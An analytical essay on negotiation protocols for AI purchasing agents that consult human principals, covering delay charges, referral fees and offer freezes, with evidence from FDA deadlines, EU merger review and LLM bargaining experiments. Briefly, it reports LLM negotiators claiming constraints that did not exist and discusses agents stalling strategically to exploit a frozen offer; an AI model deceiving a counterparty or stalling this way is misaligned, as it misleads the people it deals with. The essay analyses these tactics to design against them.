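The principal faces the same deadline. The best-known evidence on how deadlines affect considered decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992 the agency has collected fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later. The FDA immediately disputed this. Its drug evaluation director, Janet Woodcock, called the deadlines "guidelines" and denied that the agency approved drugs before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* adds that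 the agency could not reproduce the study's numbers, and that one of its officials said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline.

Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted omitting four or five of the FDA's most serious warnings, known as black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures:

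| Share of drugs with a black-box warning or withdrawal | Original study | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Approved near the deadline | 14% | 15% |
| Other drugs | 3% | 5% |

The correction reduced the ratio to three, from almost five. The corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 of the other 226, so reclassifying a few drugs would change the comparison noticeably. The study and the FDA must also have defined "near a deadline" differently, because the study counted only 88 of 314 approvals and the FDA counted the vast majority.

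Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and linked this to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli contested the analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*; Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA. A later literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, treats the link to safety problems as potential.

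Evidence from outside the US system supports the general pattern. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The comparison is observational, and the drugs that regulators leave until the last moment may differ from the rest.

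Approving a medicine takes months of expert work, far more than a purchasing manager needs to decide on $62,000 for pumps. But if principals also tend to answer near the end of a window, a reply at 1:55 is weak evidence of stalling. A longer window might also slow people who would otherwise reply quickly. In the earlier calculation, a 24-hour window cuts off few honest referrals, but a hurried "yes" counts as a success, so a possible loss of quality is harder to see.

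### Stopping the clock in merger review

Sometimes a principal can't answer until it gets information from the other side. The manufacturer might want the pumps' pressure rating before it agrees to $62,000. Letting the window run while the supplier looks this up seems unfair. European merger law has a rule for such cases, and its history shows how a party can use the rule to gain time.

When companies notify the European Commission of a merger, the Commission has 25 working days for a first review, or 35 if the companies offer changes to protect competition. A case that isn't settled by then goes to an in-depth investigation of at least 90 more working days. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as approved. The Commission may suspend the deadline when one of the companies is responsible for a delay, because they could otherwise gain by withholding information. The law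 sets no limit on how long a suspension may last.

Ormosi (2011), in *Tactical Dilatory Practice in Litigation*, studied 214 mergers from 1999 to 2009 in which the Commission intervened, for example by approving them only with changes. The law reserves suspension of a review for exceptional circumstances, but the Commission reported 40 suspensions, in nearly a fifth of these cases. They lasted 33 working days on average and up to 116. First reviews took up to 43 working days excluding suspended time and up to 147 including it.

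Ormosi argues that some companies withheld information on purpose, because stopping the clock gave them time to prepare an acceptable offer and avoid an in-depth investigation. When General Electric and Agfa notified a deal in May 2003, the Commission stopped the clock after two days because information was missing, and restarted it in June. The companies offered changes on 2 July. Five days later the Commission stopped the clock again because they hadn't answered another request. They supplied the documents in November, together with a better offer, and won approval on 5 December without an in-depth investigation. The second pause lasted more than four months, almost as long as the investigation would have taken.

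The timing fits a deliberate delay but doesn't prove one, since the companies may have needed months to collect the documents. Ormosi concludes from wider statistical evidence that delay in the first review can benefit everyone if it leads to a settlement that would otherwise have come after a longer investigation. He did not find the same benefit from suspensions during the in-depth stage, and suggests this is because the companies that delay at that point are the ones that lose little by it.

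Requests for information can also burden the side that receives them. In *Requests for Information in Merger Cases*, Dewispelaere (2020) complains that companies in a hurry have no real way to challenge the necessity, scope or deadline of a request from the Commission.

Both problems could arise in the pump negotiation. If a question to the supplier stops the manufacturer's clock, the buyer's agent can keep its window open by asking for unnecessary documents. If the clock keeps running, the supplier can answer slowly and let the window expire. A protocol could stop the clock once per referral, until the supplier replies or a fixed time limit is reached. With a four-hour window and a two-hour limit on the stop, the pause could last at most six hours, whoever caused the delay.

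## Offers that lose value with time

A consultation window limits how long a referral can last, but an agent loses nothing by using the whole window. If the deal loses value with every hour, the agent has a reason to return as soon as it has an answer, and to skip a referral that isn't worth the wait. How well this works depends on which party loses value, and on whether the loss is based on the time taken or on the referral itself.

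### Four ways to charge

A protocol can let the whole deal lose value during a referral, so that both sides get less, or it can reduce only the share of the side that refers. It can also charge that side a flat fee per referral, which goes to either the platform or the counterparty.

Suppose the buyer and the supplier would settle on the pumps at $59,000, which gives each a gain of $5,000. A charge for time takes 10% of the gain per day, and a flat fee is $500. A referral by the buyer then has these effects:

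| Design | Buyer, one day | Supplier, one day | Buyer, three days | Supplier, three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole deal shrinks | −$500 | −$500 | −$1,355 | −$1,355 |
| Only the referring side's share shrinks | −$500 | $0 | −$1,355 | $0 |
| Flat fee to the platform | −$500 | $0 | −$500 | $0 |
| Flat fee to the counterparty | −$500 | +$500 | −$500 | +$500 |

A flat fee gives the buyer's agent no reason to return early, because once it has paid, it can stall for the whole window at no extra charge.

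If delay shrinks the whole deal, an agent can stall to pressure the other side into concessions. Each day of the agent's referral costs the supplier $500, so the supplier might lower its price by a few hundred dollars to end the pause. Fernandez and Glazer (1991) and Haller and Holden (1990) studied a similar tactic, the strike, by modelling wage talks in which a union can refuse an offer with or without striking. According to *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, they found several equilibria, some with a strike before agreement. If the deal shrinks only during referrals, an agent can either refuse an offer without shrinking the deal or choose a pause that shrinks it, so the immediate agreement of the basic alternating-offers model is no longer certain.

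Paying the fee to the counterparty wastes nothing, but it gives the supplier a reason to provoke referrals. If the supplier guesses that the buyer's agent can't go above $60,000, it can ask for $60,100 and hope to collect the $500 fee when the agent consults the buyer.

Charging by the hour is also harder in real purchases than in simulations, where software multiplies each agent's score by a discount factor. A protocol for real purchases can't reduce what the pumps are worth to the manufacturer, and it can't calculate the surplus because both reservation values are private. A daily surcharge of 1% of the price would be about $590, or 12% of the buyer's $5,000 gain.

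One way around this is to end the talks at random, with a 1% chance each day. Each side then loses an average of 1% of its gain per day, whatever the size of that gain. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied pressure from impatience and from the risk of breakdown, and found a unique equilibrium for each. But an honest three-day referral would have about a 3% chance of destroying a $10,000 deal, and the two principals would then have good reason to start again elsewhere.

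### What a slow principal costs

A charge for time can hurt an agent whose principal is slow to answer, even if the agent never makes a referral. To see why, suppose both sides lose value at rate $r$, so that a deal worth 1 now is worth $e^{-rt}$ after time $t$. Side A takes time $a$ to make a counter-offer, and side B takes time $b$. Either side can accept an offer immediately.

The calculation is the same as for a fixed discount factor per round, except that each side's factor now depends on how long it needs to reply. B's factor is $e^{-rb}$ and A's is $e^{-ra}$. If $x$ and $y$ are the shares that A and B keep when they propose, then

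$$1 - x = e^{-rb}\,y, \qquad 1 - y = e^{-ra}\,x.$$

Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{1 - e^{-rb}}{1 - e^{-r(a+b)}}.$$

When $r$ and the delays are small, $1 - e^{-rt}$ is close to $rt$. The rate then cancels out, and A's share is approximately

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Suppose the supplier takes one day to make a counter-offer, the manufacturer takes three, and the deal loses 1% of its value per day. With the supplier proposing first, it gets 75.4% of the surplus and the price is $61,537. If the manufacturer also took only one day, the price would be $59,025. Its slowness therefore costs it about $2,500, although the buyer's agent accepts the first offer and nobody waits. (To accept at once, the agent would need authority to pay that price from the start.)

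The protocol's records would show no referral and no charge, so an operator who looked only at charges would conclude that the rule had cost the manufacturer nothing.

Lowering the rate barely helps, because the split depends mainly on how the two reply times compare:

| Rate per day | Share of a supplier that replies three times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75.0% |
| 1% | 75.4% |
| 10% | 78.6% |
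| 50% | 89.8% |

The table also suggests that the protocol may not be the cause of the problem. If both principals already lose 1% a day for reasons of their own, the slow one has this disadvantage anyway, and another 1% from the protocol hardly changes the split. The rule does the most damage where delay previously caused no loss. In practice, agents might also ignore a loss of 0.1% a day, which perfectly rational bargainers would not.

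A broader mandate reduces the cost of being slow. Suppose the buyer's agent has to consult on only half of its counter-offers, without knowing in advance which ones, and can make the rest within a day. The supplier's share then falls to 67% and the price to $60,694, which saves the manufacturer about $840.

A grace period can have the opposite effect. If the protocol's charge is the only cost of delay and the first day is free, the supplier can refuse offers for free, while the manufacturer still pays for two days each time. The formula then gives the supplier the whole surplus. A three-day grace period would free both sides from the charge, but would also let an agent stall for three days without paying.

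A designer could instead set a separate rate for each side. The split depends only on each side's rate multiplied by its reply time, so charging the manufacturer a third of the supplier's rate would make the split roughly even again. Each side would then have a reason to claim that its principal was slow.

Charging only the side that refers does not change the split either. When the manufacturer decides whether to refuse an offer, it considers what it will lose before it can reply, not what it already lost while waiting for the supplier. If a referral happens, this design spares the waiting side the charge but leaves the slow principal in the same weak position.

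### Small fees and extreme splits

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, also considered bargainers who lose a fixed sum each round instead of a fraction of the deal. If the side that proposes first loses less per round than the other side, it gets everything. If it loses more, it gets only the amount the other side loses in one round.

Suppose each round of disagreement costs the manufacturer $11 and the supplier $10. The manufacturer hopes to keep $5,000 of the $10,000 surplus when it makes an offer. But when the supplier makes the offer, it can leave the manufacturer only $4,989 and keep $5,011, because refusing would cost the manufacturer $11. The supplier can therefore reject the manufacturer's offer, lose $10 and still end up with $5,001, so the manufacturer can keep at most $4,999. Repeating this reasoning lowers the manufacturer's share to $4,998, and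 so on down to almost nothing.

If the supplier proposes first, the price is $64,000. If each round cost the manufacturer $9 instead of $11, the price would be $54,009, almost $10,000 lower.

A flat referral fee has a similar effect when one agent has to consult before every counter-offer and the other never does. Suppose the deal also loses 1% of its value per round. Without a fee, the supplier proposes $59,025. If the buyer's agent has to pay $50 each time it refuses an offer and consults, the supplier can propose $61,538. The fee raises the manufacturer's price by about $2,500 even though the manufacturer never pays it, and a $100 fee would raise the price to $64,000. These prices are the same whether the platform or the supplier would receive the fee, because only the buyer's cost of refusing enters the calculation.

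Most of the price distortion comes from charging the fee repeatedly. If the buyer's agent paid the $50 only once and could then bargain freely, the supplier could propose no more than $59,075. Charging for only the first referral, and limiting the rest with a budget, would therefore distort the price much less than charging for every referral.

The theory assumes that each side knows the other's costs and how much the other values the deal. In a 1986 model by Motty Perry, the sides have private valuations and pay a fixed cost per period. They trade immediately or not at all, and the side with the lower cost makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A flat fee could therefore end some negotiations that would have led to a deal. Experiments with equal and unequal flat costs have given Rubinstein's predictions only limited support.

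A low daily fee for keeping a referral open could also encourage agents to try to outlast each other. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) models talks in which each player must pay a fixed cost every period to stay, and neither can see whether the other has paid. If only one drops out, the other takes everything. When the cost is low and the players are patient, every symmetric equilibrium is a war of attrition, in which each side keeps paying in the hope that the other will give up first. Showing both sides every payment might change this result, but the risk could remain.

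Flat fees also take a larger share of small purchases. A $50 fee is less than 0.1% of the price of the pumps but a quarter of the price of a $200 part. Buyers and sellers on eBay bargained differently over cheap and expensive items. In its summary of the research, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) attributes this difference to the fixed costs of negotiating.

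### How language models respond to discounting

Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu tested language models under discount factors in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and earn nothing if they fail to agree.

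Each agent's prompt included both agents' discount factors and the payoff formula. An agent that settled in round $\tau$ received its profit multiplied by $\delta^{\tau-1}$. The study covered 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Liang and Xu deliberately left out approval steps and human sign-off, so no agent had a principal to consult. The study therefore shows how models respond when delay reduces their profit, but not how they use referrals.

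In the 2,160 main negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and, before discounting, captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu used as a benchmark. Depending on the discount factors, this delay cost the agents between 21% and 34% of the largest possible surplus:

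| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Average rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting | Lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% | 20.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% | 33.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% | 30.2% |

The agents settled sooner when delay cost more, but not nearly soon enough. From the first row to the third, the buyer's loss per round rises from 10% to 60%, yet the talks shorten by less than one round. With a discount factor of 0.4, a buyer that settles in round three keeps only 16% of its profit.

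Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations without any discounting and compared them with the 540 in which both factors were 0.9. Without discounting, the average rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the share of deals in the first round fell from 8.5% to 4.3%. The surplus before discounting stayed almost the same, at 94.9%. Discounting by 10% per round therefore saved about 0.6 rounds but lost a fifth of the surplus, which is not worthwhile when a round takes only seconds. The comparison can't show which part of the prompt made the agents hurry, because Liang and Xu removed the payoff formula, the discount factors and every mention of time pressure together.

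The effect also varied by provider. Without discounting, Google's models went from 3.84 rounds to 4.91, while Alibaba's Qwen models went only from 3.09 to 3.33. A charge for delay may therefore speed up one company's agent but have little effect on another's.

Agents that bargained well could also take a long time. The strongest models took 3.25 rounds on average and reached deals worth 98.9% of the largest possible surplus before discounting, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and reached 91.0%. Qwen3-Max took the longest, 3.75 rounds, and discounting reduced its surplus from 98.7% to 50.8%. The much weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash settled after 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%. A charge per round therefore penalises an agent that searches for a better deal in the same way as one that delays on purpose.

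For referrals, the loss of value should be measured in hours, because a charge per round would apply to the offers before and after a referral but not to the referral itself. At 1% per day, several quick offers would reduce the deal's value very little, while a three-day referral would reduce it by 3%.

In theory, a slow reply has the same effect as a low discount factor, so the results are also relevant to the earlier calculation about slow principals. Buyers got 70.9% of the surplus when they were the patient side, with a discount factor of 0.9 against the seller's 0.4, and 40.2% when the seller was the patient side. The benchmark predicts about 91% and 13%, so patience shifted the split in the predicted direction, but by less than half the predicted amount. If language models treat slow replies the same way, a slow principal would lose less than the $2,500 in the pump example.

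Patience was the most important factor in how the agents divided the surplus, but it predicted individual deals poorly. The experiment's main factors together explained only 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%.

### Agents with a different patience from their principals

In theory, a discount factor describes how much value a bargainer loses to delay, and the bargainer acts on it, but a language-model agent acts on whatever its prompt contains. Liang and Xu therefore distinguish a principal's economic patience, which reflects its actual loss from delay, from its agent's strategic patience, which is the discount factor in the prompt. A principal that loses 30% per round can tell its agent to bargain as if it lost only 10%.

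To test whether this helps, Liang and Xu gave one agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other agent's at 0.9. They then calculated what each deal was worth to a principal whose real factor was 0.9 or 0.7. The table shows which prompt led to the highest average value for each of the nine models.

| Principal's real factor | Side | True factor was best | Higher factor was best | Lower factor was best |
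|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 models | Not tested | 5 models |
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 models | Not tested | None |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 models | 3 models | 2 models |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 models | 7 models | None |

Most sellers did best when their prompt gave a discount factor of 0.9, the most patient value tested, whatever their principal's real factor was. The sellers' results at a real factor of 0.9 therefore don't show that an honest prompt works better. There was no general rule for buyers. GPT-5-mini earned 234 more per deal for a buyer with a real factor of 0.9 when its prompt gave 0.7, in a game where two copies of the model earned about 1,430 between them.

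Liang and Xu also estimated the average gain from choosing the best prompt for each model and situation. The gain was 75 for buyers and 18 for sellers when the real factor was 0.9, and 41 for buyers and 67 for sellers when the factor was 0.7. These figures are probably too high because Liang and Xu picked the best of three prompts after seeing the results, which would produce a gain even from random variation. Still, statistical tests showed that the choice of prompt affected payoffs.

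A protocol can charge the manufacturer for every hour of delay, but the manufacturer decides whether its agent takes the charge into account. This weakens any protocol that relies on agents to respond to the cost of delay. The manufacturer may get a lower price by leaving the charge out. If both sides' true discount factor is 0.90 per round and the manufacturer proposes first, the price is $58,737. If the manufacturer's agent instead bargains with a factor of 0.99, and the supplier believes that factor is real, the price falls to $54,826.

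The supplier can do the same. With both agents at 0.99, the price is $58,975 and the buyer's advantage disappears, but both agents now act as if delay loses them almost nothing. If they take until round three to settle, as many of the models did, their principals lose 19% of the surplus. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when both principals choose their prompts strategically.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, each agent also saw the other's discount factor. A real supplier can't read the buyer's prompt and has to judge the buyer's patience from its behavior, which gives the manufacturer another reason to make its agent hold out. The agent's statements would be a poor guide. Liang and Xu used another language model to compare messages with private reasoning and found that 9.4% of turns claimed a constraint that didn't exist. They call these labels exploratory because no human annotators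 had validated them.

A protocol could make the delay charge harder to ignore by adding it to the offers. After a long referral, the buyer's agent might receive an offer of $62,000 plus a $300 delay charge. An agent instructed to keep the total cost down would then take the charge into account, whatever its discount factor. But the charge would appear only after the delay, so the protocol would also have to tell the agent what a referral costs before the agent makes one.

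Weaker models may get the extra arithmetic wrong. The study's prompts forbade loss-making deals, yet 36.2% of the agreements in GPT-4o-mini's negotiations were loss-making, compared with none in those of the three strongest models. A flat fee makes such mistakes more likely than a percentage of the gain does, because only a flat fee can turn a small profit into a loss.

Liang and Xu advise firms to limit delay in advance with caps on rounds, escalation rules for stalled talks and final-offer procedures for urgent contracts. An agent has to obey a cap that the protocol enforces, no matter how patient it has been prompted to be.

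## Freezing the offers on the table during a referral

Even with a charge for delay, at noon the supplier could withdraw its $62,000 offer, raise the price or sell the pumps to someone else while the buyer's agent is away. A freeze removes some of these choices until the referral ends.

### Three kinds of freeze

The narrowest rule forbids the counterparty from withdrawing or worsening its offer during a referral. The supplier has to keep its $62,000 offer open until four o'clock, so the manufacturer knows it can still accept that price.

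Under a different rule, which binds the side that refers, the buyer's agent can't withdraw its $58,000 offer while it consults, and the supplier can end the pause at any time by accepting it. This protects the supplier from an agent that announces a referral, finds cheaper pumps and withdraws its bid. However, in the ordinary alternating-offers protocol the $58,000 offer would no longer be open, because the supplier rejected it by countering with $62,000. For the rule to work, the protocol would have to keep each side's latest offer open after the other side has answered it.

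A full standstill bars both sides from acting, much as the Human Escalation Mechanism draft does inside one organisation. Neither agent can exploit the other's absence, but the standstill also blocks helpful moves. For example, the supplier couldn't drop its price to $59,900 at noon, even though the buyer's agent could have accepted that price without asking anyone.

Most of what follows concerns the first rule, because an honest agent needs it most and a stalling agent gains most from it.

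### Approval for an offer that has gone

Without a freeze, the buyer's agent may come back at four with permission to pay $62,000 and find that the price is now $63,000. It would then need a second referral, which a budget of one would not allow. If the supplier has a 5% chance of withdrawing its offer in any given hour, the offer survives a six-hour referral only 74% of the time. Accepting $62,000 saves the manufacturer $2,000 compared with buying elsewhere, so the risk of withdrawal costs it about $530 on average. A purchasing manager also has less reason to spend an afternoon studying an offer that may not last until evening.

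A referral suggests to the supplier that the buyer is seriously considering $62,000, and a supplier that can change its price may try to get more. Without such news, a supplier has little reason to withdraw an offer. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) treats the right to withdraw offers as a protocol design choice, and argues that when time has value, rational players won't waste it on offers they later take back. A follow-up, *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), applies the same intuition to offers that need the other side's consent.

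### A free option

A freeze also gives the referring side something for nothing. Take a supplier whose offer stands at 100, the current market price. By the end of the consultation window the market price will be either 90 or 110, with equal chance. If it is 110, the buyer accepts the frozen offer and saves 10. If it is 90, the buyer ignores the offer and buys at the market price. The freeze is therefore worth

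$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 5$$

to the buyer. It costs the supplier the same 5, because half the time the supplier has to sell at 100 what it could have sold for 110, and it gets no benefit when the price falls. In finance, a right to buy at a fixed price is a call option, and buyers normally pay for one.

The option is worth more if it lasts longer. When prices drift up and down at random, the value of an offer made at the market price grows with the square root of time. It is roughly

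$$0.4\,s\sqrt{T},$$

where $s$ is the typical (standard deviation) price movement in one day and $T$ the number of days. If pump prices move by $100 in a typical day, a one-day freeze is worth about $40 and a four-day freeze about $80. For copper or electricity the sums could be much larger.

An honest agent gets this option too, but a stalling agent now has a new reason to use the entire window. Even if its principal answers at 10:05, the agent can wait until the last minute to see how the price moves. A freeze therefore weakens the effect of a charge for delay.

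Recent evidence suggests that language-model agents would treat a frozen offer in this calculating way. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played a buyer and a seller. The seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a unit to the buyer's needs, which raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then had an option to buy it for $15,000.

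In one version, a buyer that declined the option couldn't buy at all. Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games, and every game ended in a sale. In another version, the buyer could let the option lapse and name its own price. No seller adapted the unit in any of those 288 games, because each expected the buyer to offer almost nothing once the seller had spent the $8,000. Yao and colleagues checked this by telling separate buyer agents that the seller had adapted, and none offered more than $1,000. Human sellers in an earlier experiment with the same structure invested in 67% of pairs. Removing the agents' instruction to maximise profit didn't change the sellers' choices in either version.

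A frozen offer resembles the second version, because the buyer's agent can accept $62,000 or return with a lower counter-offer. The freeze limits what the manufacturer pays but doesn't guarantee the supplier a sale, so the supplier reserves stock or prepares drawings during the pause at its own risk. Only a rule against tougher demands after the pause would limit how low the buyer's agent could go. The experiment had no referrals and no changing market price. Its buyer could also make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, which gave it far more power than the pump buyer has.

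### Padding, short validity and late offers

A supplier that expects to give away an option will change its offers. In *Option Values and Bargaining Delays*, Avery and Zemsky (1994) studied a version of Rubinstein's model in which the item's value can change during the talks and both sides see it change. Every offer then gives the other side an option, and patient players make conservative offers to limit that option's value.

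For the supplier, a conservative offer is a higher price. How much it has to add depends on how many buyers refer. Assume that a share $q$ of buyers refer, and that the rest accept immediately because they prefer this supplier's pumps. With a margin $m$ on top of 100, the supplier earns $m$ from each immediate sale and loses an average of $(10 - m)/2$ on each referral. It breaks even when

$$(1-q)\,m = q\,\frac{10-m}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m = \frac{10q}{2-q}.$$

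The margin is 1.1 if one buyer in five refers and 3.3 if half do. If every buyer refers, the supplier has to ask for 110, which makes the frozen offer useless. Buyers who never refer also pay for the option.

Padding can also create referrals. If a supplier willing to sell for $59,980 adds $40 for a one-day freeze, it will ask for $60,020. The buyer's agent could have accepted $59,980 on its own authority, but it has to consult the manufacturer about the higher price.

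Instead of raising the price, the supplier can let its offer expire sooner. In *Outside Option and Optimal Bargaining Dynamics* (2022), a hiring firm chooses both the wage and how long the worker may consider it, knowing that a competing offer could arrive in the meantime. Halving the time removes only 29% of the option's value, but a short deadline is very effective against a freeze. If an offer is valid for twenty minutes and the freeze can't extend it, the buyer's agent has no real chance to consult. If the freeze extends it to four hours, the supplier has to keep the offer open for longer than it chose, and will raise its price to compensate. A protocol could set a minimum validity for all offers, so that suppliers at least know what commitment they are pricing.

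The third response is for the supplier to hold back its good offer until the buyer's agent has used its only referral. A referral budget already gives the supplier some reason to do this, and a freeze adds another. The supplier loses nothing by having an opening offer of 110 frozen, and once the buyer's agent has no referrals left, the supplier can offer 100 without giving the buyer the option of keeping that offer open during a referral.

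### Concessions that cannot be taken back

An offer that stays open may also change how quickly the two sides move towards each other. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, study talks that either party can abandon for an outside outcome that depends on the offers made so far. They assume that each concession improves the other party's outside outcome, and that this outcome is less efficient than an agreement. Under these assumptions, concessions have to be gradual.

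Their earlier working paper, *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations* (1995), shows why. Two parties divide a surplus of 1 by taking turns to concede parts of it, and neither can reclaim what it has conceded. Either can call an arbitrator, who splits the unconceded part $X$ equally, at a cost $c$ to each party. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be what each has received so far. If party 1 now concedes an amount $C$, it gives up the chance to call the arbitrator and collect $X_1 + X/2 - c$. Party 2 can then call the arbitrator and collect $X_2 + C + (X - C)/2 - c$. Party 1 should concede only if it expects at least the first amount, and party 2 will settle for no less than the second. Together they can't receive more than 1. Since $X + X_1 + X_2 = 1$, this means

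$$1 + \frac{C}{2} - 2c \le 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C \le 4c.$$

Discounting complicates the algebra slightly but leaves the limit in place. With a surplus of $10,000 and an arbitration cost of $500 each, no concession can exceed $2,000, so an agreement without the arbitrator takes at least five concessions. If arbitration were too expensive to be a threat, two concessions of about half the surplus each would be enough. Cheaper arbitration makes the concessions smaller and the talks longer, until it becomes so cheap that both parties call the arbitrator immediately.

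A temporary freeze meets these assumptions only in part. During a referral, the supplier's $62,000 offer improves the buyer's fallback, because the buyer can look for other pumps and return to that price if it finds none. But this improvement ends when the window closes, whereas the concessions in Compte and Jehiel's model are permanent. Accepting a frozen offer also wastes only time, while their result requires a wasteful fallback. They also found that if only one party can call the arbitrator, the parties agree in two periods instead of conceding gradually. A freeze that binds only the counterparty looks more like that case, although each side can use it when its turn to refer comes.

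A freeze of a few hours is therefore unlikely to cause gradual bargaining on its own. The danger would be greater if an expired referral went to a paid arbitrator who split the difference between the frozen offers. With the sides at $58,000 and $62,000, the award would be $60,000, and every $100 either side had conceded beforehand would have moved it by $50 in the other's favour. Each side would have good reason to concede in small steps. The 1995 paper describes a similar version without an arbitrator, in which the parties can leave with what they have already gained and settle the rest at a later round of talks, which costs each of them $c$ to enter.

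Limits on changing positions can affect the final split as well as the pace of negotiation. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2004) analyses a procedure in which two players state claims and then compromise or issue an ultimatum. If they can't revise their claims, they reach the Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains. If they can revise them freely, they reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain.

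The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are the same in a simple division of money, but they differ under a fixed mandate. If the manufacturer can never pay more than $60,000, the buyer could gain at most $10,000 and the supplier at most $6,000. The Nash solution is then a price of $59,000, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is $57,750. The procedure is quite different from alternating offers and has no pauses, so the $1,250 gap doesn't measure the effect of a freeze. But it does show that a designer can't assume holding the sides to their positions is neutral.

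### Firm offers in law

The United Nations (1980) Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods covers sales between businesses in different countries that have adopted it. Under Article 16, a seller can normally revoke an offer until the buyer sends an acceptance. The seller can't do so if the offer indicates that it is irrevocable, for example by stating a fixed time for acceptance, or if the buyer reasonably believed the offer would stay open and acted on that belief. Lawyers have disagreed about whether a stated deadline is enough to make an offer irrevocable, because in common-law countries it only sets the time when the offer lapses. A protocol should therefore say explicitly that an offer is irrevocable during a referral.

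Section 2-205 of the US Uniform Commercial Code is narrower. In the D.C. Council's version, published with the official comment, a merchant's offer is binding without payment if the merchant makes it in a signed record and promises to keep it open. It stays binding for the stated time, or a reasonable time if none is stated, up to three months. According to the comment, the section is meant for current offers, not long-term options. If the buyer pays, the parties can agree on any period. The three-month limit would rarely matter for a referral of a few hours, but it reflects the same concern about giving away a valuable option for free.

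Under both laws, the promise to keep an offer open normally comes from the side that makes the offer. In a protocol with a freeze, the other side triggers that commitment by announcing a referral. In a similar case, where the buyer supplies a form containing the promise, the US code requires the seller to sign that clause separately. It is unclear whether a supplier meets this requirement by joining a platform and accepting its general rules. The platform could avoid the question by having each agent include the promise in every signed offer.

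Under the convention, an agent that sends filler offers while it waits also risks losing the frozen offer. A counter-offer with a different price counts as a rejection, and a rejection ends even an irrevocable offer. If the buyer's agent repeats its $58,000 offer at noon, it could lose the $62,000 offer that the freeze was meant to preserve. The parties may agree on different rules, so a protocol could let a frozen offer survive a counter-offer, but it would need an explicit rule.

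### Ways to pay for the option or shrink it

The simplest remedy is to charge for the freeze. In the example with prices of 90 and 110, if the buyer pays the supplier 5 for the freeze, neither side gains on average. Other designs change the option itself. The table shows the buyer's gain or loss compared with buying at the market price once the window closes. The supplier's result is the reverse.

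| Design | Market price falls to 90 | Market price rises to 110 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's offer of 100 frozen, no charge | 0 | +10 | +5 |
| Buyer pays 5 for the freeze | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Buyer's own offer of 98 also frozen | −8 | +10 | +1 |
| Index adjusts the offer for 60% of the price change | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| Supplier may withdraw if the price moves by more than 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

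A paid option differs from an ordinary referral fee because it compensates the supplier for a specific loss. The price is hard to set. A supplier that sets it can overcharge a buyer's agent that it knows has to consult. If the protocol sets it, the designer needs to know how much prices move, and the charge should rise with the length of the window. If the payment is credited towards the purchase, the supplier keeps it only when the buyer walks away, so the deposit would have to be 10 instead of 5 for the supplier to break even.

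Freezing both offers gives each side an option against the other. If the market price falls to 90, the supplier accepts the buyer's offer of 98, and if it rises to 110, the buyer accepts the supplier's offer of 100. The closer the offers are, the more nearly these options cancel out, without any payment between the two sides. Freezing the offers also lets the supplier end an obvious stall by accepting. A buyer's agent that plans to refer can weaken this protection by first making a very low offer. If the buyer's offer were 90, the supplier would gain nothing from holding it, and the buyer's advantage would return to 5.

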